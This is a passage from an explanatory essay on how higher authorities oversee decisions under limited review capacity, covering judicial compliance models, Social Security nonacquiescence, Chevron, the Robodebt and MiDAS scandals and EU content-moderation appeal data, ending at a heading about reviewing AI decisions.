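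The sample makes the insurers look much better than the appeals do, but it also reveals errors that appeals missed. Patients appealed only 7.5% of denials in 2019. If 13% of denials were wrong, at least two-fifths of the wrong ones went unchallenged, even if every appealed denial was wrong. According to the AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials for admission to skilled nursing facilities, and the inspector general warned in a later report that this "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed."

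## Why do officials follow the rules when review is so unlikely?

Judges and officials mostly follow the rules that higher courts set, even though hardly anyone checks their individual decisions. Fear of getting caught, the reason Shapiro gave, is the obvious explanation. A formula based on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime gives a sense of how strong that reason is. A self-interested official complies when

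p × s > g

The threat of review deters an official only if the penalty for being caught, multiplied by the chance that a reviewer catches and reverses the bad decision, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If that chance is 1%, an official who could save an hour by skimming a file will read it only if the penalty is worse than losing 100 hours. The Supreme Court reviews about 1 in 730 appeals court decisions, and at that rate the penalty would have to be at least 730 times the gain.

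A higher court can't dismiss federal judges, demote them or cut their pay. A judge who is reversed loses the outcome they preferred, may have to reopen the case and may feel embarrassed in front of colleagues. These consequences matter, but they are unlikely to matter hundreds of times as much as the satisfaction of deciding a case the way the judge thinks is right. If deterrence explains why judges comply, the chance of review must be much higher than average in the cases where they are tempted not to.

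### Auditing the suspicious cases

*Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) models how a higher court could choose which cases to review. In the model, a conservative higher court oversees a more liberal lower court in disputes about police searches. Both want to admit evidence from mild searches and exclude it from very intrusive ones, but the liberal court has a lower threshold for exclusion, so they disagree only about searches between the two thresholds.

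The lower court knows everything about the search. The higher court initially sees only the lower court's decision and the obvious facts, such as whether the police entered a home or had a warrant. If the liberal lower court admitted the evidence, the higher court can safely leave the case alone, because it would have admitted the evidence too. If the liberal lower court excluded the evidence, the search may have been outrageous or one of the disputed ones. The higher court accepts the exclusion if the visible facts already look bad enough. Otherwise, it reviews some of these cases at random.

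Cameron and colleagues count a wrong outcome as a loss of 1 for either court, and reversal as an additional loss of ε for the lower court. If r is the chance of review, a lower court that defies the higher court in a disputed case expects to lose r(1 + ε), and one that complies loses 1 for certain. It therefore complies when

r > 1 / (1 + ε)

This is the deterrence formula with g = 1 and s = 1 + ε. If ε is 0.5, the chance of review must exceed two-thirds. If the chance of review is 1%, ε must exceed 99.

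In this model, the lower court sometimes defies the higher court even when review is well targeted. If the lower court always complied, the higher court would have no reason to spend effort on reviews, and once it stopped reviewing, the lower court would stop complying. The lower court therefore defies just often enough to make review worth the effort. In a worked example from the article, the higher court reviews two-thirds of the suspicious exclusions, but for some searches the lower court still excludes evidence in 64% of the disputed cases. When review takes too much effort, the higher court stops reviewing cases on a subject altogether. Cameron and colleagues suggest that this may be why the Supreme Court rarely hears shipping cases any more.

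The study tested the model on 273 search cases that losing parties took to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986, when the Court was more conservative on searches than most appeals courts. A random sample of over 1,100 published decisions included only 18 that the Court reviewed, so the study added the other reviewed search cases and adjusted the statistics to compensate.

| Appeals court's decision | Estimated chance of Supreme Court review |
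|---|---|
| Admitted the evidence | Near zero, rising to about 15% for the most intrusive searches |
| Excluded it, liberal opinion writer | About 50% |
| Excluded it, more conservative writer, milder search | About 50% |
| Excluded it, more conservative writer, more intrusive search | About 18% |

The Court reviewed only 7% of appealed search cases overall, but that average badly understates the risk for a liberal judge who wanted to exclude evidence. If the chance of review is 50%, the penalty has to be only twice the gain from breaking the rules to deter a judge.

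The Supreme Court reviews decisions that exclude evidence much more often than decisions that admit it, but the model may not be the reason. Petitions against exclusion come from the government, the Court's most successful petitioner, while petitions against admission come from criminal defendants. The Court might therefore favour the first group even if it ignored the lower court's politics. The drop from 50% to 18% is better evidence for the model, since the government lost in both groups, but that estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant by the usual standard. Kastellec and Lax add that the measure of intrusiveness may be distorted because it comes from cases the Court chose to hear. The study also examines only which cases the Court reviewed, not whether lower courts complied more when review was more likely.

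### Dissent as a warning

A higher court can also learn about defiance from inside the lower court. Federal appeals judges usually sit in panels of three, and a judge who thinks the other two are disregarding the law can write a dissent, which can alert the higher court as a fire alarm alerts Congress. In *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec model a judge who dissents in the hope of triggering a reversal. Dissenting takes work, and the dissenter shares some of the embarrassment if a higher court reverses the panel.

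On a three-judge panel, the threat of a dissent can make the majority follow the rules, so that no dissent is needed. A panel that never divides may therefore be under effective supervision. But the higher court has limited capacity for review, so the majority will sometimes risk review in a case it cares about. If the third judge dissents in minor cases as well as serious ones, the higher court learns less from each dissent, so it reviews fewer of them and the majority complies less. Even a judge who shares the higher court's views exactly would dissent too often, because that judge thinks about the case at hand and not about the value of future warnings.

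*Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2016) tests how dissents affect rehearings, using decisions from 1986 to 2002. All the active judges of an appeals court can vote to rehear a case that three of them have decided, and they do so in about 1% of cases. The estimated chance of a rehearing was 3% when the dissenter's politics were far from the majority's and 17% when they were close. Judges apparently pay more attention to a dissent that they can't attribute to politics. Dissents also had more effect when the panel's politics differed sharply from the full court's, raising the chance of a rehearing by about 46 percentage points, compared with three points when the two were close.

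If the chance of review is 17%, the penalty must be about six times the gain from breaking a rule to deter an official. A higher court could review more cases by spending less effort on some of them, for instance by reversing obvious mistakes without a full hearing. Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni (2025), in *Reviewing Fast or Slow*, find that this option can increase compliance but also distort the decisions of lower courts, even those that share the higher court's views. A judge might avoid a correct but surprising ruling because it would look wrong at a glance.

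Some evidence suggests that potential dissenters change what panels do, but fear of reversal by the Supreme Court may not be the reason. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller found in 1998 that judges were more willing to set aside their own leanings and uphold an agency's reading of a statute when the panel was politically mixed. The effect was stronger for conservative judges, but fear of reversal should have made it stronger for liberal judges, because the Supreme Court was conservative at the time.

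### Do judges act as if they fear reversal?

Klein and Hume (2003), in *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*, tested the deterrence explanation more directly. If judges comply because they fear reversal, they should comply most when review is most likely. Klein and Hume compared 450 appeals court decisions about searches, 15 from each year between 1961 and 1990, with predictions of what the Supreme Court would have decided.

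They then estimated how likely the Supreme Court would have been to review each case if the appeals court had gone the other way, using signs the judges could have noticed beforehand, such as an existing conflict between appeals courts or a trial judge's decision to publish an opinion. Where the estimated chance of review was 10% or less, the appeals courts reached the predicted result in 50 of 52 cases. Where it was above 80%, they did so in only five of nine. With the judges' politics and the predictability of the case held constant, raising the chance of review from 10% to 50% lowered the chance of the predicted result by about six percentage points, whereas deterrence should have raised it.

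Rising caseloads provided another test of the deterrence theory. The appeals courts decided 2,681 cases on the merits in 1961 and 19,322 in 1990, so a judge in 1990 could expect much less scrutiny of any one decision. Klein and Hume estimated that compliance fell by about two points over the period, but the margin of error allowed for a fall of more than ten. Appeals courts complied slightly more if the Supreme Court had recently reversed them unusually often, which did fit the theory.

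One objection is that the cases most likely to reach the Supreme Court are also the hardest ones, where judges may not know what the justices want or may care most about getting their own way. Klein and Hume reply that they adjusted for how predictable each case was. They also argue that judges have more to fear in important cases, because a reversal can set a national precedent they dislike.

Their measure of compliance is a more serious problem. Kastellec and Lax used a simulation to show how unreliable such predictions can be. They also point out that the method labels 61% of the liberal decisions in the sample as defiant but only 14% of the conservative ones, although liberal and conservative panels had similar overall rates. If the predictions are worst in unusual cases, the kind the Supreme Court tends to take, the errors could hide a real fear of reversal.

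The study therefore can't rule out that judges care about reversal, but it makes it hard to believe that fear of it explains most of their compliance. Klein and Hume make the same distinction, and note that trial judges might worry more because higher courts review their work far more often. Fear may also matter more for some issues than others. Smith (2014), in *Law, Fact, and the Threat of Reversal From Above*, argues that appeals judges are freer to follow their preferences in disputes about facts than in disputes about legal rules, because higher courts are less likely to review factual disputes.

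### How appeals can bias an unbiased judge

Fear of reversal doesn't always make judges more accurate. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert 2019) models a trial judge who favors neither side and disagrees with the appeals court only by honest mistake. The losing side decides how hard to search for that mistake, and a side with more money searches harder.

Let π be the judge's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff should win. The judge values a correct final outcome at δ and loses k if reversed. The plaintiff's and defendant's costs of preparing an appeal are c_P and c_D. The judge rules for the defendant when

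(1 − 2π)δ + (δ − k)(π² / c_P − (1 − π)² / c_D) ≥ 0

The first term reflects the merits, and without the second, the judge would rule for whichever side had more than a 50% chance of being right. The second term comes from the appeal and disappears only if k equals δ or the two sides' expected searches balance.

Suppose appeals cost the plaintiff nearly twice as much as the defendant (c_P = 2, c_D = 1.1) and δ = 1. A judge who doesn't mind reversal (k = 0) will rule for the plaintiff whenever π is above about 30%, relying on the wealthier defendant to find any mistake. A judge who hates reversal (k = 6) will rule for the plaintiff only if π is above about 56%, because a wrong ruling against the defendant is more likely to come to light. The same appeal system can therefore favour the weaker side or the stronger one, depending on how much the judge dislikes being reversed.

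Appeals also affect how hard judges work. If judges' own investigations are reasonably reliable, those who mind a wrong outcome more than a reversal will investigate less than they would without appeals, and leave some of the work to the losing party. Judges who mind reversal more will investigate more.

The appeals court can see that the judge leans towards one side, but it may still uphold the decision. An appeal may identify no clear error because the loser failed to find one, or because the loser found and withheld evidence that the judge was right.

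Hübert's paper has no data on how large these effects are, but the imbalance it describes is common. In federal civil rights cases filed in 2016, 26% of plaintiffs had no lawyer, compared with 2% of defendants. The model assumes that every loser appeals and that the court considers every appeal, so the bias would probably be smaller where review is rare.

### Rules as one's own standards

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that theories based only on penalties leave out how rules look to the people who accept them. Someone who watches traffic long enough can predict that cars will stop at a red light, but most drivers treat the light as a reason to stop, and they will criticise someone who drives through it even if no police are nearby. Hart called this attitude the "internal point of view". He thought ordinary citizens might obey the law purely from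 fear, but that a legal system could exist only if its officials accepted its basic rules as common standards for their own work.

If judges take this view of precedent, they should follow a new ruling whether or not they expect anyone to check. *Judicial Compliance in District Courts*, by Chen and Frankenreiter, studies cases that were pending in lower courts when a higher court ruled on the same area of law. Higher courts assign judges at random, so the direction of a ruling depends partly on who is sitting, which is unrelated to the pending cases. Lower courts were 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to decide the way the higher court had. The effect was not significantly different when the higher court had reversed a decision.

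The random assignment makes this good evidence that rulings change later decisions, and not just that judges at both levels think alike. It is weaker evidence about why trial judges follow new precedents. The loser can appeal as of right, so a judge who feared reversal would also follow them.

Judges' own accounts support Hart's view. According to Klein and Hume, appeals judges who spoke to the political scientist J. Woodford Howard for a 1981 book claimed not to care much about reversal and ranked the Supreme Court's likely reaction low among their influences. Judges have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, so cases where they followed rules they hated are more persuasive. Robert Cover's *Justice Accused* (1975) describes judges before the Civil War who opposed slavery but still sent people who had escaped back to their enslavers, because they believed the law required it.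 Professional norms made these judges follow the law reliably, even though the results were terrible.

Klein and Hume think judges' wish to reach legally sound decisions is an especially likely explanation for compliance, though they admit their data can't prove it. They also suggest that busy judges may follow precedent because it saves time. Concern for reputation could also contribute, since colleagues and lawyers may think less of a judge who ignores settled law. None of these motives depends on the chance of review in a particular case, so they can survive a large rise in caseloads. Their effect still depends on whether judges know the rule and which institution's rules they regard as binding.

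### One ruling, many cases

Even when officials follow precedent willingly, a ruling doesn't affect every claim it is relevant to. Suppose an appeals court interprets a benefits rule that applies to 10,000 claims a year. The ruling clearly settles 80% of those claims, 90% of the officials deciding them learn about it, and 90% of those officials apply it. The ruling then governs 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the claims, or about 6,500, even though the court reviewed only one.

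Some rulings are much clearer than others. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court told the police which warnings to give before questioning a suspect in custody, and an officer can carry them on a card. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), it told judges to consider all the circumstances when deciding whether the evidence justified a search warrant. A rule like the one in *Gates* adapts better to unusual facts, but two conscientious judges can apply it to the same evidence and disagree.

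Officials may also never hear about a ruling. The staff who first decide disability claims work from the Social Security Administration's manuals rather than court opinions, so a ruling usually reaches them only if the agency includes it in their instructions. That gives the agency's leaders considerable power over whether a precedent has any effect.

### When Social Security ignored the courts

In the early 1980s the agency's leaders used that power to keep court rulings from affecting other claims. The agency had begun a large review of people already receiving disability benefits, and between 1981 and 1984 it told nearly half a million of them that their payments would stop. About 200,000 won their benefits back on appeal.

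The federal appeals court for the western states ruled in 1981 and 1982 that the Social Security Administration generally couldn't stop someone's disability benefits without evidence that the person's health had improved. The agency followed the rulings for the people who had sued but announced that it would not apply them to anyone else, even in the same states, a practice called nonacquiescence. Someone who lost benefits under the agency's rule could expect to win in court, but first had to go through every level of appeal inside the agency. People who were too ill or discouraged to do that lost benefits they should have kept under the court's rulings.

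Deterrence failed because when the agency lost a case, it usually had to pay only the benefits it already owed, and sometimes the claimant's legal costs. The penalty s was therefore only slightly larger than the gain g, so the agency would have changed its behaviour only if its chance of losing in court had been close to 100%.

Professional norms didn't solve the problem either, because the agency's hearing judges had two authorities to follow. The courts had declared the law, but the agency told its judges that its own policy was binding until it said otherwise. A hearing judge who wanted to follow the rules could therefore apply the policy that the court had rejected. The agency had also started to review extra decisions by hearing judges who awarded benefits unusually often. In 1984 a federal trial judge found that the hearing judges could reasonably have felt pressure to make fewer awards.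 The agency was far more likely than a court to check their work, and its scrutiny pushed them away from the courts' rulings.

The agency argued that it ran a national programme and couldn't keep changing its rules from region to region. That is a fair reason not to apply a western court's ruling in New York, where another court might disagree, but a much weaker one for ignoring the ruling in the western states, where the same court would hear the next appeal. Samuel Estreicher and Richard Revesz argued in 1989 that an agency could justify ignoring a court within its own region only temporarily, while it made a reasonable effort to change the court's mind. Harry Pregerson, a judge on the western court, was harsher and compared the policy to the states' attempts before the Civil War to nullify federal law.

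People who had lost benefits then brought a class action. In 1983 a trial judge in Los Angeles ordered the agency to follow the appeals court, but Justice William Rehnquist put part of the order on hold. The next year Congress settled the question of disability benefits by voting unanimously to require evidence of medical improvement in most cases, but it did not ban nonacquiescence. The agency later softened its position and in 1990 adopted its present system of formal notices.

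### Keeping national law uniform

The Social Security dispute was partly about who should keep federal law the same across the country when the Supreme Court can't hear enough cases to do it. In *One Hundred Fifty Cases Per Year* (1987), named after the number of cases the Court was then hearing, the law professor Peter Strauss argued that so few decisions couldn't keep a dozen regional appeals courts consistent with one another. If each court chose the reading it thought best for every unclear statute, the same agency would soon face different rules in different places.

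Strauss saw a solution in *Chevron* (1984), in which the Supreme Court had told judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute that the agency administered. Judges who disagreed about the best reading could still agree that the agency's was reasonable. The agency would then apply one interpretation nationwide, and the Supreme Court would have fewer conflicts to resolve.

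As an invented example, suppose an unclear statute has two possible readings, and each of 12 appeals courts independently has a 70% chance of preferring the first. The chance that all 12 choose the same reading is only 1.4%. If each court instead has a 95% chance of finding the agency's reading reasonable, the chance that all 12 accept it is 54%. Real courts read each other's opinions, and few questions reach all 12, so agreement is more common than these figures suggest under either approach, but deference would still make conflicts less likely.

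The drawback is that courts may uphold a reading they think is wrong. *Chevron* also let a new administration replace one reasonable reading with another, so the law could be the same in every state and still change after an election.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and may no longer accept an agency's reading just because the statute is unclear. They can still treat the agency's view as informative, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain in force.

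In the majority opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts answered the argument about uniformity. He doubted that *Chevron* had produced much uniformity, because judges had applied it inconsistently and often disagreed about whether a statute was unclear. He also saw little value in having every court adopt the same wrong interpretation. The first point is a good reason to think that Strauss overestimated the benefits. The second carries less weight for someone running a national benefits programme, where treating people in different states alike has some value even if the rule is imperfect.

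Appeals courts will probably disagree about agencies' statutes more often now. The Supreme Court decides fewer than half as many cases as it did when Strauss wrote, so more of those disagreements are likely to last. When two appeals courts disagree, an agency will have to apply different rules in different regions or go back to ignoring one of the courts.

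## What happened when automated systems decided faster than people could review?

Software that applies a mistaken rule can harm hundreds of thousands of people before a reviewer sees a single case, whereas an official who misreads a rule usually harms only the people whose files they handle. The software's mistakes are correlated errors, which recur across many decisions because they share one cause. Australia made such errors on a large scale in the 2010s with its Robodebt scheme, as did the US state of Michigan with a fraud-detection system called MiDAS. Online platforms now automate far more decisions than either government did, and the European Union publishes enough data to compare those decisions with the appeals against them.

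### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Tax records usually give only a total for a longer period. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services automatically compared tax records with the income people had reported, going back to the 2010–11 tax year. If the tax figure was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, the software spread the tax figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result.

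Suppose a student earns $26,000 between July and December, then claims benefits from January to June while earning nothing. Averaging spreads the income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, so the student appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. The method works only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits rarely have. According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, a Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) later found that this use of averaging was inconsistent with social security law.

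Before the Robodebt scheme, staff followed up about 20,000 mismatches a year. By late 2016, the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly 50 times the earlier rate. When the scheme ended in November 2019, it had produced $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

Someone who disputed a debt could ask the department to reconsider, then appeal to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard these cases in private. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and similar decisions followed. The department did not appeal any of them, but it "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to the Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading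 your own obituary*.

The department avoided setting a precedent by not appealing to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, much as a repeat player in court settles a case it might lose. The US Social Security Administration, by contrast, had announced that it would ignore certain court rulings, so claimants' lawyers knew which rulings to cite. Most people who received a Robodebt notice could not have known that a tribunal had already rejected the method used against them.

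Many people paid. While the appeal route was open, the scheme collected more than $720 million, about 42% of the amount the government had claimed, which the government eventually refunded. This total doesn't show how many people accepted their debts, because the department could also take money from tax refunds and later benefits.

Heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 didn't stop the scheme either, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that it outlasted several inquiries by oversight agencies. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, then challenged a debt in the Federal Court, but the government cancelled it before the court could rule. The government also cancelled Deanna Amato's debt, but her case continued because the two sides still disagreed about interest. In November 2019, more than two years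 after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for Amato's debt.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income that month. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government refunded payments on about 430,000 debts, and the settlement added almost $112 million in compensation.

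### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency started using software called MiDAS in October 2013. The agency was short of money after the recession and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). MiDAS compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and a missing or late reply could lead to an automatic finding of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of four times that amount.

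MiDAS ran without human backup until August 7, 2015, and reopened claims from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, about 2,400 a month, while it ran without that backup.

People could appeal to the agency and then to a judge, but many didn't find out about the accusation in time. The agency sent notices to old addresses and to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The state auditor concluded in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, which kept people from filing timely appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

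The auditor found that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. When the agency later re-examined the findings that the computer had made alone, it found that 93% were wrong and that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people. In this case, the reversal rate was a good guide to the error rate because so few of the fully automated findings were correct that it hardly mattered which ones people appealed.

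The agency then turned to about 28,000 findings in which staff had played a part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. This is almost the same mistake as Robodebt's. Staff involvement apparently did little to prevent it, probably because staff also treated the averages as evidence.

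Some of the people whose findings the agency reversed may really have been overpaid, because the agency overturned these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't. The 47.5% therefore includes accusations that the agency couldn't prove, though an agency shouldn't find someone guilty of fraud without proof.

Journalists, lawyers and auditors helped expose the fault. A local television station had been reporting on false accusations for about a year by the April 2016 audit, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Claimants had also sued, and Congressman Sander Levin pressed for a review of every automated finding. Michigan agreed to broad reforms in 2017. In 2022 the state's highest court ruled that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights,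 and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Claimants had waited nearly nine years for that settlement, according to the Ford School.

The software also remained in use after the scandal. In a letter to the state auditor, the agency's director, Dale (2023), acknowledged the 93% error rate and wrote that work on a $78 million replacement had begun only the year before. By then, the agency had long since returned fraud decisions to its staff.

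### Billions of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content and to file a copy in a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded 3.8 billion of these decisions in the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 245 a second. Platforms made 43% of them without human involvement.

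A user who disagrees with a platform's decision can complain to the platform, go to an independent dispute body, or go to court. The platform must not let software alone decide the complaint. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the complaints and disputes that the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025.

| Level of review | Number | Share of moderation decisions | Decided against the platform |
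|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation decisions, March–September 2026 | 3.8 billion | 100% | |
| Internal complaints, July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 1.2% | 39.1% |
| Out-of-court disputes, July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 0.0002% | 85.5% |

On these figures, the dispute bodies ruled on about one moderation decision in 490,000. The shares are rough because the periods don't match and the complaint count leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which published no outcomes. Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* points out that Google Shopping accounts for most of the decisions in the database. Nearly all of those remove product listings that don't belong on the site, so the overall complaint rate is a poor guide to how often people contest the removal of a post.

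Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) allows a fairer comparison because it covers one platform over one period, January to June 2025. Meta removed 23.8 million posts and other items from Facebook in the EU, 81% of them automatically. Users appealed about 9.5% of the removals, and Meta restored about 35% of those items, or 3.3% of everything it had removed. Some of the appeals and restorations relate to removals made before January.

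| Reason for removal | Removed automatically | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3% | 94% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% |
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% |

Appeals tended to succeed more often where software removed most of the content. Software may make more mistakes than people do, but the kinds of content also differ, and users may not appeal them equally readily. They may appeal a nudity decision only when it is plainly wrong, for example, but contest almost any accusation of bullying. The cybersecurity figures are the most worrying, because few people appealed and nearly all of them won. A single fault, such as software wrongly treating a safe website as dangerous, could produce that pattern.

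Meta also closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the EU in those six months. Many were probably fake, which would explain why users appealed only 3.5% of the closures. On Instagram, it closed 43.7 million accounts, received appeals against 27% of the closures and restored 4.6 million (Meta, 2025). Across both platforms, users filed about 107,000 complaints a day about removed posts and closed accounts, and the median complaint took 0.9 hours to decide, so few can have received much individual thought.

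Platforms' own accuracy figures may also cover only some of their decisions. TikTok reported that its software dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions, according to Global Dating Insights. TikTok removed about 112 million items in that period, so roughly 2.5 million automated removals would have been wrong. But TikTok reversed 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million decisions, according to Maynard's figures. Both could be true if many complaints concerned things other than removed content, which the 97.6% would not cover.

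Platforms can also suspend users who repeatedly file baseless complaints. Maynard counted 1.65 million of these suspensions in the same half-year, 1.5 million of them at YouTube, which reversed its decision in only 9.6% of complaints. Many of the complaints were no doubt baseless, but the company that made the original decision also decides who has complained too often.

### Rulings without evidence or force

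Much of the dispute bodies' 85.5% reversal rate probably comes from missing evidence rather than from platforms handling complaints badly. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Ireland, can rule for the user by default if a platform doesn't send it the disputed content within 30 days. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, of which 7,378 were defaults. Users won 88% of all cases but only 59% of those in which the Centre's staff saw the content.

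Users who had lost an account were the least likely to get a real review. The Centre accepted more than 5,000 of their disputes but received the relevant content for fewer than 150. It ruled against the platform in 35% of those, well below its rate in other disputes. A default ruling appears in the statistics as a win for the user, even though nobody outside the platform has checked whether the suspension was justified.

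Platforms don't have to obey any of these rulings. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues give figures from User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. Users who won the same complaint could therefore expect very different results depending on the company.

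In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) blame many of the system's problems on its fees. They describe a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that influenced the law. Participants playing the platform made more accurate decisions when an outsider could overrule them. The outsider's ruling was binding, and the user paid a noticeable fee, which the platform refunded if the user won. The final law made rulings non-binding and the fee optional. Users can choose among eleven bodies, so a body that charges them loses business. All eleven are now free to users, while platforms pay whether they win or lose.

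Shavell's argument about appeal fees also supports charging users, but Sullivan and colleagues draw on their work with an industry partnership of platforms, which have an interest in fewer disputes. About half of the 24,000 disputes that reached Appeals Centre Europe fell outside its remit or lacked necessary information, which supports Sullivan and colleagues' concern about quantity. The 59% reversal rate in cases where staff saw the content is evidence against that concern, because users were right more often than not. A fee also wouldn't make platforms hand over evidence. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* summarised an outside study that lists fees, the exchange of case information and the implementation of rulings among five problem areas.

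### The Oversight Board

Meta also funds an Oversight Board, whose members include academics, journalists and former politicians. The Board selects a few of the many appeals it receives and issues binding rulings on individual posts. It also makes non-binding recommendations about Meta's rules, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains.

The Board decides only dozens of cases a year. Even if it decided 100, all about posts removed from Facebook in the EU, it would review only about 1 in 476,000 of those removals. It usually overturns Meta's original decision, but it picks its cases, and Meta often admits the mistake once the Board asks about it. Like the US Supreme Court, the Board can matter at this scale only by changing rules.

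The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and says that Meta has implemented, is working on or reports already doing 74% of them. Because of these recommendations, Meta now labels content made or altered with AI, which affects far more posts than the Board could read. The 74% overstates the Board's influence, though, because it includes recommendations that Meta says it was already following.

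Evidence about what happened to users afterwards is more limited. The Board ruled on posts that used the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" (death to Khamenei). The number of Instagram posts containing the slogan later rose by 29%, according to Mr Branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog summary of the Board's own report. The change in enforcement plausibly contributed, but use of the slogan also rises and falls with the protests.

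The Board's influence depends on Meta's cooperation. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, changes that the Board later criticised as hasty. The Board did not review closed accounts in its first five years, although Meta's account closures on Facebook far outnumber its post removals, and it planned to start with a pilot in 2026. On balance, the Board's rulings have changed policy at scale in areas where Meta was willing to change it.

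### Finding a shared fault and fixing it

The faults in Robodebt and MiDAS persisted mainly because correct rulings in single cases didn't oblige the agencies to change their methods, not because reviewers lacked the time to find the faults. If 93% of MiDAS's fully automated findings were wrong, a reviewer who reread two at random had a 99.5% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.07²). One tribunal member identified Robodebt's flaw from individual appeals. Reviewing more cases would still have helped more people individually.

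| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | About 430,000 refunded debts | 53,633 fraud findings |
| Shared fault | Income averaged across fortnights | Often, wages averaged across a quarter |
| Why appeals didn't stop it | The department ignored rulings it had lost | Many people learned of the finding too late |
| Time in operation | More than four years | 22 months |
| What exposed it | Press criticism, then litigation | Press reports, lawsuits and audits |

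The government probably cancelled Masterton's debt because a lawsuit that threatened Robodebt's whole method was far more dangerous to the department than losing single debts at the tribunal. The Australian Government later acknowledged the Royal Commission's finding that institutional checks and balances should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

Online platforms' published data could help outsiders find faults that affect many decisions, even though platforms make too many kinds of decision for a single fault to explain their reversal rates. For each EU language, Meta reports the share of automatically removed Facebook content that it later restored, from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. Meta warns that some restored posts did break its rules and that some mistakes never come to light, so the Maltese figure doesn't prove that the software is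 worse in Maltese. But it gives an auditor a good reason to sample Maltese posts, which no individual appeal would have done.

Correlated errors also have one advantage over scattered human mistakes, because an agency can correct them all together once it admits the fault. A tribunal hearing 5,000 Robodebt appeals a year would have needed 86 years to get through 430,000 debts, but the government cancelled them with one policy decision. If hundreds of officials had each made different mistakes, someone would have had to reread every file.

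That advantage depends on records that show how the agency reached each decision. Australia could identify the debts that relied on averaging and cancel them as a group. Michigan had to review each finding that people had helped to make, because the reasons for them varied. Cancelling debts as a group also meant that some Australians who really had been overpaid no longer had to repay the money. That was probably acceptable, given the cost of investigating so many old debts individually.

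Refunds could not undo the scheme's other harm. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

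## What would fixed review capacity do against an AI that makes a million times more decisions?

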